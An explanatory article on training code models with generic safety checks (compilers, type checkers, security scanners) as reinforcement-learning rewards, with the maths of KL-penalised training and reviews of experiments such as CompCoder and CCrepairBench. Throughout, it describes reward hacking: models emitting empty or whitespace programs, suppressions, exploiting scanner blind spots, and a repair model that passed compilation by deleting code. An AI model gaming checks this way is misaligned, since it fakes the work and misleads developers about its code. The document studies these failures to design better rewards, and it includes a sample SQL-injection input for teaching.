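# Generic safety checks as reward signals for training code models

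## What generic safety checks are and how they become training signals

Code models are language models that write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Developers usually train them in stages, first on large collections of existing code, then on examples of good answers, and often, last, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs and a score for each one is used to update the model. Developers need to produce very large numbers of these scores automatically, and they most often use a set of tests for the particular task. Generic safety checks are another option. A generic safety check is any automatic test for a property that people want in almost every program, such as compiling or staying within the bounds of an array, and it needs no description of what the program is for.

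Programmers have run these checks on their own code for decades to catch mistakes in programs they were already trying to get right. But when a check supplies the training signal, the model shifts towards whatever the check accepts, whether or not that code is safe or useful.

### One function under several tools

This short Python function looks up a user by name in a database:

```python
def find_user(conn: sqlite3.Connection, name: str) -> list:
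    query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The second line pastes the text in `name` directly into a database command. The command works as intended if `name` is "alice". If it is `' OR '1'='1`, the condition holds for every row, and the function returns the whole table. Security engineers call this flaw SQL injection. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software weakness types that scanners use to label their findings.

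Python's compiler checks little more than grammar, so it accepts the function. A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind without running the program. For instance, mypy, a type checker for Python, reports an error when a program adds 1 to text from the keyboard. A type checker will normally accept this function too, because `name` is text and the database call takes text. PEP 675, a proposal to extend Python, introduced a type for text written directly in the source code. LWN, a news site for programmers, shows a nearly identical function failing the type check once the database library declares that it takes only such text. The check depends on that declaration, and in *Accepting PEP 675* the Python Steering Council expected trouble in tightening widely used interfaces that currently take any string.

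Two security scanners give different results for the function. Bandit, a scanner for Python, looks for SQL-like strings that the program assembles from parts. The documentation for its rule *B608* shows the warning for a line like the second one above: possible SQL injection, CWE-89, medium severity, low confidence. (Confidence rises to medium if the assembled string goes straight into an `execute` call.) CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, reports an injection only when it finds a path from where an outsider supplies data to where the database runs that data, so it reports nothing for the function in isolation. The example in CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* puts the same kind of query inside a web page handler that takes the name from the visitor's request, and CodeQL reports an injection in that case. The fix is to write a placeholder in the query and pass the name separately.

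A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test that looks up "alice" passes, but one that looks up "O'Brien" would fail because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and the database rejects the command. A test author could therefore happen to find the flaw without thinking about security.

### Three families of check

Compilers and type checkers check whether a program obeys the rules of its language. These rules cover grammar and, depending on the language, whether each operation suits the values it receives. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a temperature converter that declares the temperature as text and then tries to divide it. The type checker mypy reports the impossible division. It also reports a missing return type declaration,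 which is more a matter of tidiness than of safety.

Static analyzers look for defects in source code without running it, and those that focus on security are also called scanners. Some, such as Bandit, match patterns. Others trace data, including the detector that Yao and colleagues built for their training experiments. It marks user inputs as sources and database calls as sinks, for example, then checks whether data from a source can reach a sink along any possible execution path without first being made harmless. With other sources and sinks, it can detect other weaknesses, covering 18 CWE types in all. A clean result means only that no rule matched, so the code may still have flaws.

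Memory-safety verifiers try to prove that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, had GPT-3.5 write C programs, kept the 112,000 that compiled, and ran a verifier called ESBMC on them. ESBMC searches for an execution that violates a stated property and, if it finds one, prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of states leading to the violation. It also checks arithmetic. In a program that adds two numbers, it found that entering 2,147,483,647 and 1 gives a sum too large for the variable, so the result comes out negative. When ESBMC finds no violation, the program may still have flaws beyond the depth that the available computing power allowed it to search.

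None of these tools needs a specification of the task, because the property they check comes from the language or from a catalogue of known weaknesses. Tihanyi and colleagues mention a prompt that asks for a board game "in an artistic style". A test for that would be hard to write, but ESBMC can still check the resulting program for bad memory accesses. Functional correctness, meaning that the program does what the task requires, is different for each task, and developers usually measure it with unit tests written for that task.

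### False negatives and false alarms

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning about safe code, and a false negative is unsafe code that the checker accepts. A blind spot is a whole kind of unsafe code that the checker accepts.

Both appear in a GitHub bug report about CodeQL, *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*. Bandit flagged a user's function that assembled a database query from text, but CodeQL did not. The person who replied explained that CodeQL had no description of pandas, a library for handling tables, and that this was at least one reason it missed the result. They also guessed that Bandit's looser approach finds more and probably raises more false alarms. That seems right, because a query assembled entirely from strings inside the program is safe but can still match Bandit's pattern. Tool builders have to trade missed flaws against false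 alarms, and Yao and colleagues chose to warn too often rather than too seldom, partly to push the model towards code that is easier to reason about.

Some flaws leave little for a rule to match because they consist of missing code. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scrambles a password with a standard function but omits the random "salt" that makes stolen password lists hard to crack. Every line in the program is ordinary. Static analyzers identified the relevant weakness in only 15% of the study's working but insecure programs.

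In ordinary development, a person looks at each warning and can dismiss a mistaken one. In training, the checker's errors directly affect what the model learns. A false negative rewards unsafe code, and a false alarm penalises safe code, so the model may stop using a sound coding pattern because the checker cannot analyse it.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

The simpler method is filtering. Developers collect programs written by people or by the model itself, discard those that fail the check, and train the model to imitate the rest (supervised fine-tuning). The model doesn't train on the rejected programs, so nothing in training directly penalizes it for writing programs like them.

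In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly samples programs for a prompt, the check scores them, and an update makes high-scoring programs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared filtering with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using a small model. Filtering worked better when the developers drew fresh samples from the model as it changed than when they sampled once at the start. Reinforcement learning, which also makes wrong answers less probable, worked better still. Because the comparison used mathematics problems, it is only weak evidence about how the methods would rank for programs and safety checks.

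Two algorithms recur in the experiments on code. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, PPO. In its usual form, a second network estimates how much reward to expect, and the update depends on how far the actual reward was above or below that estimate. PPO also limits each update: once the probability of an output has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%, in the direction that the reward favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0, training averaged −0.39 without the limit and 0.82 with a 20% limit.

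*DeepSeekMath* introduced the second, GRPO, which doesn't need the extra network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it compiles and 0 otherwise, and two of the model's eight programs compile. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two that compile score about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight compile, or none do, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal. For that reason, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

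Either algorithm can include a KL penalty. The training program keeps a reference copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began, and lowers the reward as the trained model's output distribution moves away from the copy's. (GRPO subtracts the penalty from the training objective instead of the reward, with much the same effect.) PPO's limit keeps each step small, while the penalty limits the total drift from the reference copy. Developers add it mainly to keep the model from heavily exploiting flaws in the reward. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it and takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier.

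### Why developers want these signals

Yao and colleagues point out that unit tests take effort to write for each problem and cover only part of a program's behaviour, while program analysis runs on any program without task-specific design. Security tests are even harder to obtain because their author must already know which flaw to look for. Passing ordinary tests is also weak evidence of security. Rahman and colleagues found that 24–60% of working programs from open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) failed a security test, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, two frontier models.

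Checks can also help when tests alone give the model too little to learn from. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) tested three open models on competition-style programming problems. The best, DeepSeek-6.7B, wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time but passed all the tests only 14.3% of the time; StarCoder2-7B passed them all 1.3% of the time. A reward given only for passing every test would be zero for most programs, and a program that failed only to print its answer would score the same as gibberish. The paper therefore gives partial credit. A program scores 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, plus up to 0.4 more in proportion to the tests it passes. The paper also adds a term for Bandit's findings, making this a combined reward, which depends on both safety and function. A safety-only reward would keep just the Bandit term.

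There is little evidence so far that this works. In a pilot with 20 prompts, the best variant passed at least one test on only one prompt, and the security term never varied because Bandit flagged none of the programs. The results from before training are more informative. Scanners can flag very little in a program that does not parse, and StarCoder2-7B, which produced the fewest working programs of the three models, had the highest security score, at 99.7%. DeepSeek-6.7B produced the most working programs and had the lowest score, at 96.3%.

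### What the evidence has to settle

Such a reward might teach a model safer habits, or it might only increase how often the model produces the kind of code it could already write. *DeepSeekMath* found signs of the second outcome in mathematics, where reinforcement learning improved the answer that most of a model's samples agreed on but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right.

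A program can pass a check without being safe if the checker has a blind spot for its flaws or if a suppression hides them. A suppression is a comment or setting that stops the checker from reporting a warning. An empty file also passes most scanners, because it does nothing. These are forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Another question is whether rewarding safety during training reduces functional correctness. Separate averages for safety and correctness can hide the answer, because the programs that are safe may not be the ones that work. The joint pass rate avoids this problem by measuring the share of tasks on which the same program passes both the safety check and the functional tests. Yao and colleagues report all three figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, before they trained it, on database tasks much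 like `find_user`. The model passed the functional tests on 60% of tasks, the security check on 46%, and both on only 27%.

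## What a safety-only reward selects for

Suppose a developer rewards a code model for passing a scanner and for nothing else, and adds a KL penalty of strength β. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Simple mathematics gives the distribution that does best:

```
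new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z
```

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that any distribution scores β × (log Z − D), where D is its KL divergence from the distribution in the formula. D is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so no other distribution scores as high as the one in the formula. This theorem covers all possible distributions over programs, but a real model can represent only some of them, and training may not find the best of those.

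### Conditioning on a pass

A pass/fail check gives a reward of 1 or 0. The formula then multiplies the probability of every passing program by exp(1/β), leaves the failing programs unchanged, and rescales, so passing programs keep the same odds relative to each other. As β approaches 0, the factor grows without limit, and the distribution approaches the starting model conditioned on passing. Sampling from the starting model and discarding the failures gives this same limiting distribution.

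Dymetman proves that as the penalty weight β approaches zero, the best distribution converges to the starting model's distribution filtered to outputs that pass. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all the distributions that always pass, this filtered one is closest to the starting model in KL divergence. So filtering a model's own samples and running reinforcement learning with a weak penalty have the same ideal target.

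The calculation does not refer to the task, so the effect on correctness depends entirely on the starting model. The table shows two invented prompts as examples. "Clean" means the scanner reports nothing, and "trivial" means a program that does nothing, such as an empty file.

| Kind of program | Prompt A, before | Prompt A, conditioned | Prompt B, before | Prompt B, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
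| Correct, flagged | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Correct, clean | 20% | 50% | 30% | 73% |
| Wrong, clean | 19% | 47.5% | 10% | 24% |
| Wrong, flagged | 20% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Trivial | 1% | 2.5% | 1% | 2% |
| **All correct** | **60%** | **50%** | **40%** | **73%** |

A safety-only reward raises correctness on a prompt if correct programs pass the check more often than incorrect ones, and lowers it if they pass less often. Prompt A might be a database task on which the model's usual working solution pastes text into the query, while its programs that pass the check often get the query wrong. A third of the correct programs pass and half of the incorrect ones do, so the reward lowers correctness. On prompt B, the model's careless programs tend to be both broken and insecure. There, 75% of correct programs pass and 18% of incorrect ones do, so the reward raises correctness.

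The joint pass rate rises on both prompts, from 20% to 50% and from 30% to 73%. It cannot fall under exact conditioning, which keeps every correct and clean program while shrinking the total. Whether prompt A got worse depends on the user. A user who would reject flagged code anyway is better off, but one who would have repaired the query by hand now gets a working program less often.

The same calculation can be done with measured figures. Yao and colleagues tested a model on database tasks before training it. Of its clean programs, 59% worked (27 divided by 46), compared with 60% of all its programs, so keeping only the clean ones would barely change correctness. This is only a rough guide because the figures pool many tasks. Some tasks may be easy to do both safely and correctly, and reinforcement learning changes the mix of programs within each task, not the mix of tasks.

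A moderate penalty gives a result between the two columns. On prompt A, β = 1 gives 64% clean and 56% correct, while β = 0.2 gives 99% clean and 50% correct. The same β has different effects on different prompts. By Dymetman's formula, a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time.

Conditioning also never produces a program that the starting model could not already write. This fits the signs in *DeepSeekMath* that reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability among answers the model could already produce. However, a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a safe habit learned on one task might carry over to another where it was rare. The theorem does not cover this transfer because it treats each prompt separately.

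### Why training can end somewhere worse

Without a penalty, β is zero and the formula no longer applies. Every distribution that puts all its probability on passing programs earns an average reward of 1, including the conditioned model and a model that answers every prompt with an empty file. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat across these distributions.

A trivial program and a working one get the same reward, but training may favour the trivial one. A working database function answers one request, while an empty file passes the check for every request, so a model needs to learn only one output to get full reward on every prompt. (*Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that a string of spaces can be enough when the check is a compiler.) Updates from different prompts would all push towards the same output. This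 is a conjecture about how training behaves, and the equal rewards don't prove it.

A small penalty breaks the tie, but a model that writes only trivial programs may still outscore one that falls slightly short of perfect conditioning. Suppose that on prompt A, one model keeps the starting model's proportions within its clean programs and within its flagged ones, but the scanner still flags 5% of its output. A second model always writes a trivial program, which is a large change because trivial programs made up only 1% of the starting model's output. At β = 0.1, the first scores 0.88 and the second 0.54. At β = 0.01, the first scores 0.943 and the second 0.954, while perfect conditioning would score 0.991.

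Dymetman argues that this situation is common, because a language model can easily learn to repeat one passing output, but matching the conditioned distribution means adjusting the probabilities at every branching point in the text. He tested the idea on a toy model that generated three-symbol sequences, which passed if the first and last symbols matched. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it could not represent the conditioned distribution. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences. Dymetman calls the general claim a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

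An early experiment with code fits the prediction. In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) trained a small GPT-2 model on Python functions, and 56% of the model's samples compiled. Rewarding compilation alone, with no penalty, raised the rate quickly but shrank most of the functions to one line. To keep the output natural, they also tried multiplying the reward by the program's probability under the starting model, but the model ended up writing the same two-line function over and over. A different algorithm, which trained the model directly towards the starting model's distribution conditioned on compiling, raised the compilation rate and shortened the functions only slightly. These models wrote functions without any prompt, so the experiment measured loss of variety and complexity, not failure at a task.

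However, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass/fail reward, policy gradient methods (the family that includes PPO and GRPO) converge to the passing policy closest to the starting one even without a penalty. Each update reweights samples the model already produces, so nothing pushes the model toward a distant solution. If this held for a scanner reward, the empty file on prompt A would end at about 2.5%. Their experiments support the general idea. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and no penalty on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. But those rewards required the right answer, so no single output could have earned full reward on every prompt.

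The theorem also assumes a convex family of policies and certain regularity conditions, which neural networks may not satisfy. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently even in a very simple model, one that has a separate adjustable score for each possible program and uses a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. A plain policy gradient step raises the score of each passing program in proportion to its current probability, so the most common passing program becomes more likely relative to the others. Because correct programs come in thousands of variants and the empty file is a single string, an empty file at 1% may start out more common than any individual correct program.

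This probably overstates the problem for a real network, where similar programs share parameters and their probabilities tend to rise together. Still, Dymetman found that his toy model collapsed under a weak penalty even when he enlarged it enough to represent the conditioned distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues' result is a reason to expect some pull towards the starting model, but it doesn't rule out collapse.

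GRPO stops learning from a prompt once every sample passes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the weight that GRPO gives to a passing sample when a fraction p of the group passes: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p) + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight is about 1.2 when 40% pass, 0.33 when 90% pass, and zero when all pass. At zero, only the KL penalty, if there is one, still changes the model, and it pulls the model back towards its starting point. With eight samples per prompt and a 95% pass rate, about two thirds of the groups give no reward signal because every sample in them passes.

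Once every sample in a group passes, none scores lower than the rest, so the reward no longer pushes a model that writes sensible programs towards empty ones, but it also can't lead a model that writes empty files back to sensible programs. Mroueh proves that in an idealised version of GRPO with a KL penalty, passing outputs keep their original proportions throughout training, so empty files never displace sensible programs that pass. In real runs, the result may depend on which passing programs become common early in training, but this is again conjecture.

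### Blind spots

The same arithmetic applies when the scanner misses some flaws. Suppose 20% of the starting model's programs are safe, 70% are unsafe and flagged, and 10% are unsafe but missed. The measured pass rate is 30%. Conditioning on a pass raises it to 100%, but a third of the output is still unsafe, because the safe and missed programs remain in their original ratio of two to one.

This is still a large improvement on the starting model, which wrote unsafe code 80% of the time. A clean result is also exactly as reliable as before, since one in three passing programs was unsafe at the start too. But the scanner can't find any of the remaining flaws, so a developer needs a different scanner, security tests or human review to measure them.

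The gain depends on the share of unsafe programs the scanner catches. Rahman and colleagues measured a catch rate of only 15% on working but insecure programs. At that rate, conditioning would reduce the unsafe share in this example only from 80% to 77%.

Conditioning leaves the ratio of safe to missed programs unchanged, but an optimiser that searches for reward could make it worse. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested how easily a simple search finds incorrect answers that a checker accepts, which the paper calls silent false positives. One of its checkers for arithmetic answers had deliberate bugs, such as accepting the right number anywhere in the text. The search repeatedly kept the answer templates that earned high rewards and altered them. It reached an average reward of 0.967 with this checker, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of the answers. When the search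 used the stricter checker as its reward, the average reward and the fraction of answers that checker accepted were both 0.762.

Ray planted the bugs himself and trained no language model, so his results are weak evidence of how fast a code model would find a real scanner's blind spots. They do show that a search with access only to the reward can concentrate on a checker's errors. A blind spot is most dangerous when the unsafe code is easier to write than the safe version, because the model then finds the unsafe code sooner.

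### Adding function to the reward

A combined reward also needs evidence that the program works. Let the safety score be 1 for a clean program and 0 otherwise, and the function score be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The two scores can be combined in several ways, which differ mainly in how much reward they give a program that is clean but fails its tests, or passes its tests but isn't clean.

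A weighted sum gives a program α for safety and 1 − α for function. A product multiplies the two scores, so a program gets 1 if it has both properties and 0 otherwise. A gate gives credit for one property only if the program also has the other. A gate on function gives 1 − α to any program that passes its tests, plus α if it is also clean. A gate on safety gives α to any clean program, plus 1 − α if it also passes its tests. The table shows what each reward gives and the formula's result for prompt A, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

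| Reward | Correct, clean | Correct, flagged | Wrong or trivial, clean | Wrong, flagged | Correct at the optimum | Correct and clean at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 49% |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1 − α | α | 0 | 89% | 70% |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 93% |
| Gate on function | 1 | 1 − α | 0 | 0 | 97% | 76% |
| Gate on safety | 1 | 0 | α | 0 | 87% | 84% |

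All four combined rewards are highest for programs that are both correct and clean. As β approaches zero, they all produce the same result, with every program correct and clean, provided that the starting model sometimes writes such programs. The choice between them matters when the penalty is stronger or when such programs are rare.

In a weighted sum, an empty program earns α and a correct but flagged one earns 1 − α, so the empty program earns more when α is above 0.5. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of an empty program over a correct but flagged one by about 7.4. On hard prompts where the model never writes a program that is both correct and unflagged, this pushes the model away from working code.

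GRPO makes this threshold sharper because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose half the samples in a group are empty and half are correct but flagged. With α = 0.6, their rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, which GRPO turns into scores of +1 and −1. With α = 0.51, the rewards are almost equal, but the scores are the same. If α is just below 0.5, the signs swap. A developer who sets α slightly above 0.5 as a mild preference for safety would therefore favor empty samples in such groups as strongly as with a much higher α.

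A product removes the reward for empty programs but gives the model less to learn from. If the model writes a correct and clean program 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain none, and those groups give no signal. False alarms also do more harm under a product, because a correct and safe program that the scanner wrongly flags earns the same as a broken one. A gate on function reduces both problems because working programs earn something even when flagged, and it still gives empty programs nothing. However, it produces a lower share of correct and clean programs at the same β, as the table shows.

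All of these repairs require tests or other evidence that the program works for each task, which removes part of the appeal of generic checks. Weak tests also limit the repair, because a program can pass them and earn the function score without doing the task.

### Rewarding progress with potential-based shaping

A coding agent is a model that edits a project over many steps, and a single reward at the end gives it little guidance along the way. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding each step using information from compilers and language servers. A language server is a program that supplies a code editor with error messages, definitions and safe renaming. Zhang defines a potential, a score for the current state of the project. In the worked examples, the potential loses 0.5 for each error or warning, gains up to 0.4 if an edit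 is ready to apply safely, and gains up to 0.1 for confidence that the agent has located the right piece of code.

The agent's reward for a step is the change in potential. In one example, a rename cuts the number of warnings from five to two, safety readiness rises from 0 to 1, and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The reward for this step is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. A tool error, such as a conflict when applying an edit, reduces the reward by 0.5. Zhang intends these rewards to supplement one for completing the task.

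Rewards of this form go back to a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on when extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Over a whole episode, the changes in potential cancel except for the last potential minus the first. Every attempt at a task starts from the same project, so the first potential is the same for all of them. If the final potential is also the same for every possible ending, the extra reward adds a constant to every attempt and can't change which one is best. Developers can ensure this by setting the potential to zero when the episode ends. (With discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, the sum cancels in the same way, and a final potential of zero still works.)

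If the final potential isn't fixed, the extra reward favors a clean project at the end, however the agent got there. Suppose a project starts with five warnings, completing the task earns 1, and only the warnings affect the potential, with each one removed earning 0.5. An agent that completes the task and removes two warnings earns 2 in total. Another agent deletes the file that causes the warnings, which fails the task but earns 2.5 for removing all five. If the final potential is set to zero, both agents earn 2.5 in extra reward, so the one that completed the task has the higher total, 3.5 compared with 2.5.

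Zhang adds two conditions. The state from which the agent acts must include the quantities in the potential, and tool errors must not carry a separate penalty, because that penalty doesn't cancel and may change the best policy.

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can't make that policy safer, and the compiler's messages can only help the agent find it sooner. To change which final program is best, the developer has to put safety into the task reward itself. Zhang reports no training experiment, so it is still unknown whether these step-by-step rewards speed up learning in practice.

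## Experiments that reward compilation

Compilation is the simplest generic safety check to reward because it gives a yes-or-no result without running the program. Later experiments, unlike the early one by Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, gave the model a task and then rewarded it for code that compiles, so they provide more evidence about how this reward affects useful code.

### CompCoder

In 2022, Wang and colleagues built CompCoder from CodeGPT, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained further on source code. For their main experiment, they removed the last 25 tokens (the words and symbols that a model reads and writes) from each of 50,000 short Python functions and had the model fill them in. The reward was +1 if the completed function compiled and −1 if it didn't. They used a module from Python's standard library instead of a compiler, so the check covered little more than grammar.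 They trained the model with PPO and a KL penalty, using only a random 5% of the training data in each round of reinforcement learning to keep training stable.

CompCoder also has a discriminator, a small network on top of the model that predicts whether a finished program will compile. It learned from the model's most likely completions, which the compiler had labeled by whether they compiled. Training it also updated the model's parameters. At test time, the model generated several candidates, and the discriminator selected the one it scored as most likely to compile.

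With both parts, the compilation rate rose from 46.84% to 94.48%. It also rose by 33 to 50 percentage points when the model had to fill in 30 to 45 tokens. In a second task, where the model wrote a whole function from an English description, the rate rose from 70.3% to 96.2%.

Wang and colleagues also tested the parts separately on the 25-token task:

| Version | Compilation rate | Edit similarity |
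|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 46.84% | 64.47 |
| Discriminator, in training only | 64.88% | 65.46 |
| Compile reward only | 76.48% | 64.71 |
| Discriminator, in training and to pick the output | 81.96% | 65.24 |
| Compile reward, and discriminator in training only | 83.14% | 64.43 |
| Everything | 94.48% | 64.53 |

The compile reward alone accounts for about 30 of the 48 points. A version without reinforcement learning gained more than that by training the discriminator and using it to choose among candidates. A developer with a compiler could also compile each candidate and keep one that passes, without a discriminator. The 48-point gain therefore overstates how much the model learned from the reward, although 30 points is still a large gain.

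### What edit similarity can show

Wang and colleagues compared each output with the original code by edit similarity, without running any of the programs. The score is higher when fewer single-character changes would turn the output into the original. It rose only from 64.47 to 64.53, while the compilation rate doubled.

This is decent evidence that the model didn't switch entirely to trivial programs, since blank or repetitive endings would look very little like the originals and pull the average down. It is much weaker evidence about whether the completions work. Writing `<` instead of the original's `<=` changes only one character but can make a loop stop one step early. A correct completion with different variable names scores badly. Adding one missing bracket can make a program compile while barely changing its score, whether or not the rest of the program is right.

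Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran nearly the same task with a different model, the 220-million-parameter CodeT5, and also reported how often completions matched the original exactly. Their system, PPOCoder, raised the compilation rate from 52.14% to 97.68%, but exact matches rose only from 42.61% to 42.63%, or about one more function in a test set of 5,000.

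The original functions all compile, so every exact match does too. This means that about 10% of the completions compiled without matching the original before training, and about 55% did after. Some of these surely work, because there is usually more than one way to finish a function, but the results don't show how many. PPOCoder's reward also included two scores for structural similarity to the original code, so the increase isn't the effect of a compile reward alone.

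The same paper has results for translating programs between six languages. Compilation rates mostly rose, while similarity to the reference translation usually changed little. Similarity fell most when translating Python into C, from 56.8 to 52.2, while the compilation rate rose from 71% to 96%. The model may have found C that was easier to compile but further from the intended program, though without tests this is a guess.

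### The whitespace loophole

A string of spaces compiles, and Wang and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning is good at exploiting this. They also pointed out that in the completion task, if the part of the function the model receives already compiles, the model can get the reward by adding nothing of substance.

Their three remedies were the KL penalty, a minimum output length, and counting whitespace-only output as a failure. The model had to write at least as many tokens as they had removed, or at least 96 when it wrote a whole function.

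The last two remedies specifically block blank output. A long comment or a series of assignments to unused variables still compiles and is neither short nor blank. Only the KL penalty discourages such programs, and the steady edit similarity suggests that the model did not produce them on a large scale. Wang and colleagues did not remove the remedies one at a time, so their results can't show which remedies mattered.

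Shojaee and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately, on translation from Java to Python. When the reward was based on whether the code compiled, the model's compilation rate was markedly higher with the penalty than without it. So the penalty helped the model earn the reward, as well as keeping its output close to what it wrote before. The researchers attribute this to the enormous number of possible programs, which makes it easy for a model without the penalty to drift away from what it learned in earlier training.

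### Compilation as the lowest step of a graded reward

When a task comes with unit tests, compilation can serve as a step toward passing them. PPOCoder used a four-level reward scale for such tasks. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same scale and credits it to PPOCoder and an earlier system, *CodeRL* (2022).

| Outcome | Reward | Gain over the outcome above | What the gain encourages |
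|---|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't compile | −1 | | |
| It compiles but crashes | −0.6 | 0.4 | Valid code |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 | 0.3 | Code that survives the test inputs |
| It passes every test | +1 | 1.3 | Code that does the task |

The last step is worth almost twice as much as the other two together, so the scale strongly favours a working program over one that only runs. The lower steps matter when working programs are rare because they still distinguish between failed programs, as the partial credit in *SecureCodeRL* does.

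The scale still leaves an incentive to write trivial programs. Suppose that on hard problems 5% of a model's serious attempts pass, 65% run but fail a test, 20% crash and 10% don't compile. Their average reward is −0.365. A program that does nothing compiles, runs and fails the tests, so it gets a higher reward of −0.3, and again only the KL penalty discourages the model from writing it. The incentive disappears as the model improves. If 15% of serious attempts pass and 55% fail a test, with the other shares unchanged, their average reward is −0.235, which is higher than the empty program's.

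Training with this scale has raised pass rates. Shojaee and colleagues used it to train a 770-million-parameter CodeT5 on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 1.30% to 1.74%, about the same as CodeRL's 1.71%. These rates are very low by later standards, and the gain was about four problems per thousand.

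Dou and colleagues used a much stronger model, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, and a cleaned-up version of APPS. The model solved 29.2% of the problems before training and 31.7% after ordinary PPO. Their own method, StepCoder, reached 36.1% with two further changes. It started the model near the end of a known solution and gradually moved the starting point back, so that early in training the model had only a few lines to write. It also excluded from each update any code that the tests never executed. These changes added 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 from ordinary PPO, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the reward scale.

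More detailed compiler feedback has helped only a little. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes RLTF, a system that uses the compiler's error messages and their locations to give the model some idea of which part of the code went wrong. In a comparison by Dou and colleagues, RLTF solved 32.7% of the problems and PPOCoder solved 32.1%.

None of these comparisons removes the compile step while keeping the tests, so the step's contribution is unknown. The closest experiment is by Shojaee and colleagues, who added the parts of the reward one by one for Java-to-Python translation. They describe the improvement from the compiler signal alone as minor, possibly because the model receives it only once, at the end of the program. Adding the similarity scores helped more.

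### Repairing C++ by deleting it

A more recent experiment shows what can happen when a compile reward is used without other checks. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to repair C++ programs that don't compile. An obvious way to cheat at this task is to delete the code that causes the error. For example, if a line uses an undeclared variable, deleting the line removes the error but also removes whatever the line was meant to do.

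Their main reward therefore used a second, much larger language model as a judge. The judge classified each repair as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive modification or an invalid fix. A genuine fix earned 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it compiled. Anything else earned nothing, even if it compiled. They then varied how much of the reward came from the judge.

| Model | Compiles | Genuine fix |
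|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct repairs | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Judge and compiler, 0.5 each | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| Nothing for the judge's verdict | 97.0% | 0.9% |

Without the judge the model reached the highest compilation rate of all and fixed almost nothing. Sun and colleagues found that 96% of its successful compilations came from deleting code. (Their published formula pays for compiling only when the judge's score is above zero, so this run must have dropped that condition and rewarded compilation alone.)

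This is much worse than exact conditioning, the ideal result of a safety-only reward. If nearly all of the original genuine fixes compiled, conditioning would have kept the share of genuine fixes at around 50% or higher, but training reduced it to 0.9%. Deletion is a single habit that works on almost every prompt, which fits the conjecture that training favours such outputs. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001 and evidently didn't prevent the collapse.

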